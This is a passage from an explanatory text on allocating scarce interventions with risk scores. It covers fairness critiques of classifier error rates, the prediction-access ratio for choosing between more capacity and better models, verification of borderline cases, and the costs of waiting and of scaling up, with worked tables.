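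Perdomo and colleagues go further in their main argument and question whether schools needed individual scores at all. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that a student's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the student's own record does. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that targeting schools would be a much more actionable way to improve graduation. It would need less data and be easier to explain to parents.

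The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If so, a programme only has to avoid students who would graduate anyway, which a rough score can do. If some of the other students benefited much more than the rest, ranking by school or by individual risk could miss them. The researchers also warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

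### Do a classifier's statistics matter?

Narayanan concludes from failures like these that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because a classifier's error rates have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In this view, only the whole organisation that uses the algorithm can be fair or unfair, including its staff, its appeals process and the help it offers.

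A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson examined the introduction of risk scores in Kentucky's bail decisions. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the score was more biased than the judges had been. Within the same county, Black and White defendants saw similar increases in release. Nobody could have predicted this disparity from the score's error rates.

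Equal error rates can also draw attention away from a worse problem, which is that a tool may not predict what it is meant to. A hiring tool that scored everyone at random would have no bias between groups but would still be a poor way to choose staff. Hiring software vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after journalists added a bookshelf to the background.

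Other harms do not appear as differences between groups. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over a system that accused people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. Equalizing the rates of false accusation across groups would not have given those people a way to appeal. Narayanan makes a similar point about COMPAS. Even if its error rates had been the same for Black and White defendants, people could still ask whether the state should jail anyone for a crime they have not yet committed.

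An institution with 120 places and more than 120 people in need has to choose somehow. If it abandons the score, it will choose by queue, by category or by a caseworker's judgement. Those methods also have error rates, but usually nobody calculates them. Human judgement does not reliably repair a bad score either. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final decision on most patients. Black patients received 19.2% of places, compared with the 18.3% they would have received if the hospital had drawn lots among patients with similar scores.

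Narayanan does not argue for dropping scores or statistics. Older bureaucracies rationed help by category, for instance by putting certain kinds of household first, and the chapter favours combining such categories with predictions. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Narayanan and two co-authors treat a gap in error rates as a useful warning sign, not a constraint to satisfy. The hospital study supports that position. Its statistical comparison exposed the problem because the researchers compared the score with illness, which the programme existed to treat, instead of with cost, which the model had learned to predict.

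The chapter also questions whether people should set priorities in the abstract, as Singh and colleagues' weights require. It relies on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. Someone who cannot say whether γ should be 1 or 2 may easily choose between the two lists in the benefit table. One list includes 80 high-risk people and prevents about 18 cases, while the other includes 48 high-risk people and prevents 24.

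## When is it better to add capacity or improve the model than to move the cutoff?

Moving the cutoff is nearly free, so an institution should do that first. Once the highest scorers fill every place, no other cutoff will reach more high-risk people. Reaching more then requires spending money on extra places or on better information about who needs them. Adding places usually reaches more high-risk people than improving the model when places are scarce and the model is neither useless nor nearly perfect. Improving the model can still be the better choice if extra places are expensive or needless interventions cause harm.

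### Comparing extra places with better predictions

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. An agency wants to find the worst-off share b of a population, such as the people who will be out of work longest, and it can screen a share C. It ranks people by a prediction of the outcome. The quality of the prediction is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that it accounts for, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions,

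recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(C), Φ⁻¹(b); ρ) / b, where ρ² = R²

(The paper writes α for C and β for b.) Φ⁻¹(C) is the point below which a share C of a standard normal distribution lies. Φ₂ is the chance that two normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their respective points. The numerator is the share of people who are both on the agency's list and among the worst-off. With ρ = 0 the formula gives C, the same as a lottery. With ρ = 1 and C no larger than b, it gives the ceiling, C/b.

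The comparison uses the prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, introduced. If V(C, R²) is recall, then for a small increase Δ,

prediction-access ratio = [V(C + Δ, R²) − V(C, R²)] / [V(C, R² + Δ) − V(C, R²)]

When the ratio is above 1, extra capacity finds more people than an equal improvement in the model. "Equal" here means the same numerical increase, so screening another 1% of the population counts as equal to raising R² by 0.01, though the two steps may differ greatly in cost and difficulty.

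The table applies the formula to an agency that can screen 15% of people and wants to find the worst-off 15%. Gains are in percentage points of recall per extra percentage point of capacity or R², and they apply to very small changes.

| R² | Gain from capacity | Gain from R² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 2.01 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.01 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 1.64 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 3.9 |
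| 0.90 | 2.89 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 3.29 | 9.81 | 0.3 |

Better prediction helps most when the ranking is either almost random or almost perfect. When it is almost random, a little information moves many of the right people up the list. When it is almost perfect, the only mistakes left are at the edge of the worst-off group, and fixing them helps only if the cutoff is also there, which happens when there are as many places as people in that group (C = b). With fewer places, nearly everyone selected is already among the worst-off, so only more places would help.

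Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, b is between 3% and 50%, and C is no larger than b. If the model has any predictive value, the ratio also grows without limit as C approaches zero. This is because each new place then goes to somebody who is very likely to need it, while a better model only improves how the few existing places are allocated.

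The advantage of improving prediction at very low R² depends partly on the unit used to measure improvement. Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation ρ by 0.1, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.16 raises ρ by only 0.013. Perdomo measures improvement in steps of ρ, which would make the ratio for a useless prediction in the table's setting about 2.8 instead of 0.

The choice of unit stops mattering once the agency knows the prices. The rule is to add capacity if

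cost of a point of capacity / cost of a point of R² < prediction-access ratio

Suppose an agency has 100,000 jobseekers and screening each additional one costs €300, so adding one percentage point of capacity costs €300,000. The agency should pay at most about €126,000 for another point of R² if its model's R² is 0.15, and at most about €519,000 if it is 0.01. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues do not settle how to compare recurring costs, such as salaries, with one-off costs, such as linking two databases.

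### Finding the long-term unemployed in Germany

They tested these ideas on German administrative records of 553,980 unemployment spells among 274,515 people. They trained a model to predict how long a spell would last, using spells that began in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on spells that began in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, Germany's definition of long-term unemployment.

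| Screened, per 100 jobseekers | Share of long-term unemployed found | Number found | Extra people screened per extra one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 56% | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| About 40 | 75% | 11.3 | 5.3 |

A perfect model would find all of them by screening 15 people in every 100. With the real model, the agency would have to screen about 25 more to find three-quarters of them. The formula for normal distributions gives 23% and 47% for the first two rows, so it underestimates the model's performance on these skewed data.

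The researchers also compared larger steps, raising capacity or R² by ten points. When the model's predictions were useless, improving the model was better once the agency could screen 10% of jobseekers, but with the trained model, adding capacity was still better at larger budgets.

A four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did almost as well as the full model. The paper reports that the tree reduced the share found by 1 to 8%, depending on capacity, but doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points. If they are, the tree could miss up to a seventh of the people the full model finds when a quarter of jobseekers are screened. An agency can compare that loss with the cost of the extra screening needed to make up for it. Caseworkers can also explain a tree to the people it ranks.

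In a follow-up, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) examined which German records are worth collecting. Most of the gain came from records of jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency. Other data, such as demographic details, added little, so a simple rule based on that history may be enough.

### When a different goal reverses the answer

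The same 2026 study used survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash transfer programme. The programme predicts poverty from a short interview that costs about $13 per household, and it pays selected households $100. A household without an interview gets the average prediction. The planner can spend money on more interviews or on more transfers.

When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, paying more households gained far more than interviewing more of them, but cost about eight times as much. A programme that interviewed 20% of households and paid 5% had a budget split that was close to efficient. In general, a split is efficient only if the ratio of the gains from two investments equals the ratio of their costs. Otherwise the planner could gain more by moving money from one to the other.

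The researchers then gave transfers more value the poorer the household was. By this measure, the same programme was spending too little on interviews, and a new programme should put much of its initial money into data. Unlike the first measure, this one rewards telling a destitute family from one just under the line. Recall doesn't reward this either, because it counts every high-risk person equally. A programme that aims mainly to reach the very worst cases should therefore value better prediction more than the prediction-access ratio suggests.

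### Adding places for the group with lower recall

Adding capacity can also equalize recall without taking a place from anyone. In the 1,000-person example, the institution could leave group A's cutoff at 0.6 and add 39 places for group B, assigned by lottery among the 60 people in B who score 0.4. Recall in B would then rise to match A's.

| Policy | Places | Found | Recall in A and B | Needless interventions |
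|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 0.443 and 0.277 | 40 |
| Move 18 places from A to B | 120 | 76.4 | 0.354 and 0.353 | 43.6 |
| Add 39 places for B | 159 | 95.6 | 0.443 and 0.443 | 63.4 |
| Add 39 places, with a lottery among everyone at 0.4 | 159 | 95.6 | 0.511 and 0.353 | 63.4 |

The expansion needs a budget about a third larger. If the institution reserves the new places for group B, it finds as many cases as it would with an open lottery, because everyone who scores 0.4 has the same risk. With more finely graded scores it would find slightly fewer, because it would have to go further down B's list. The open lottery barely narrows the gap, so extra money does little for equity unless the institution also decides who gets the new places. A lower cutoff for B still treats the groups differently, so the legal limits on separate cutoffs apply to the new places too.

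A smaller expansion could be a compromise. Under equal recall, each extra place adds about 0.49 of a detected case, compared with 0.4 under a single cutoff, because some of the new places go back to people in A who score 0.6. About seven extra places would therefore make up for the 3.6 cases that the reallocation loses, though group A would still have about 15 fewer places than before. The institution needs all 39 extra places only if it wants equal recall without taking any places from A.

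### Checking borderline cases

An institution can also spend money on checking some people's true status before giving out places. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) proves that the institution should give places directly to the people with the highest scores and check those just below them. Checks reveal little about people who almost certainly qualify, and they rarely find a case among people who almost certainly do not.

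In the example, suppose the institution can make 80 checks. It gives places directly to the 40 people at 0.8 and to 40 of the 80 people at 0.6. It checks the other 40 people at 0.6 and 40 of group B's people at 0.4, and gives places only to those who turn out to be high-risk. On average, these are 24 and 16 people respectively, so the institution still uses 120 places. It now finds 96 high-risk people, with recall of 0.443 in A and 0.447 in B, and needless interventions fall from 40 to 24. The 80 checks achieve about as much as the 39 extra places, so they are cheaper if a check costs less than about half as much as a place.

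If q is the score above which people get a place without a check, one more check is worth 1 − q extra places. Here that is 0.4 of a place. (With the checks in use, an extra place finds 0.5 of a case and an extra check 0.2.) If the budget covers both, the best value of q depends only on prices:

q = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a place)

If a check costs a quarter as much as a place, people who score above 0.75 should get one directly.

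Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on land in a Colombian municipality where about 10% of areas contained explosives and teams could clear 10%. With as many checks as clearances, their best model raised the share of contaminated areas found from 39% to 70%. On American census data, checks raised the share of places going to low-income people from 65% to 80%. Random checks added only four or five points in each case.

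The method works only if the condition already exists and can be checked reliably. A caseworker can verify that a family is poor today, but not that a tenant will be homeless next year.

### Improvements that do not help

A model with a higher AUC, a common measure of model quality, can still find fewer high-risk people. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk person scores higher than a randomly chosen low-risk one. It measures ranking across the whole population, but a programme with few places uses only part of that ranking. In a sepsis simulation by Chan and colleagues, a model with an AUC of 0.806 could deliver up to 22.8% more benefit than one with an AUC of 0.826 when each used its best cutoff. A buyer should therefore compare models at the number of places it has. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) also shows that very coarse estimates of how much an intervention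 helps can still produce nearly the best allocation.

Waiting for more data can make a programme's allocation worse. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a programme that observes people over time before it allocates its places. Each person's prediction improves, but the people at highest risk suffer the outcome first and leave the pool, and those who remain are harder to rank. The case for acting early is stronger when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

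A programme may not be able to work out the best date from its own data. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, simulated 30 settings and looked for pairs of populations that produce identical observations but have different best dates. They found such a pair in 29 settings after two periods of observation and in 3 after four. Collecting data on more people would not distinguish the populations in a pair. However, the median unavoidable loss across the 29 pairs was only 1.4% of the achievable benefit. Longer observation often identified the best date only after it had passed.

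### When an extra place is worth less

The prediction-access ratio, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use it, ignores any harm from needless interventions, and Perdomo warns that the theory does not carry over to interventions such as invasive tests. The cost-based cutoff t can correct for this. An extra place for somebody with risk p brings a net gain proportional to p − t. A better model at a full budget replaces a needless intervention with a found case, which gains the full amount. The ratio therefore shrinks to

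prediction-access ratio × (1 − t/p)

In the table's setting with an R² of 0.15, the next person in the queue has a risk of about 0.245. If t is 0.2, the ratio falls from 2.4 to about 0.4, and improving the model becomes the better choice at equal prices. If t is 0.25, extra places would do more harm than good, but a better model would still help.

The comparison also assumes that added places help people as much as existing ones. A review of 265 randomised trials, *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale*, found that the trials most like large American tutoring programmes had effects a third to a half as large as those in the full set, mainly because effects fell steeply as programmes grew. In the 1,000-person example, the 39 extra places raise the number of people found by a fifth. If the expansion made the help about 16% less effective for everybody, the programme would prevent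 no more cases than before.

One possible cause is that a growing programme has to hire less suitable staff. *The Economics of Scale-Up* proposes testing for this before expanding. The programme recruits as if it were already large, then hires only a random sample of the people it would have taken on. This shows how well the large programme's staff would perform, at a fraction of the cost.
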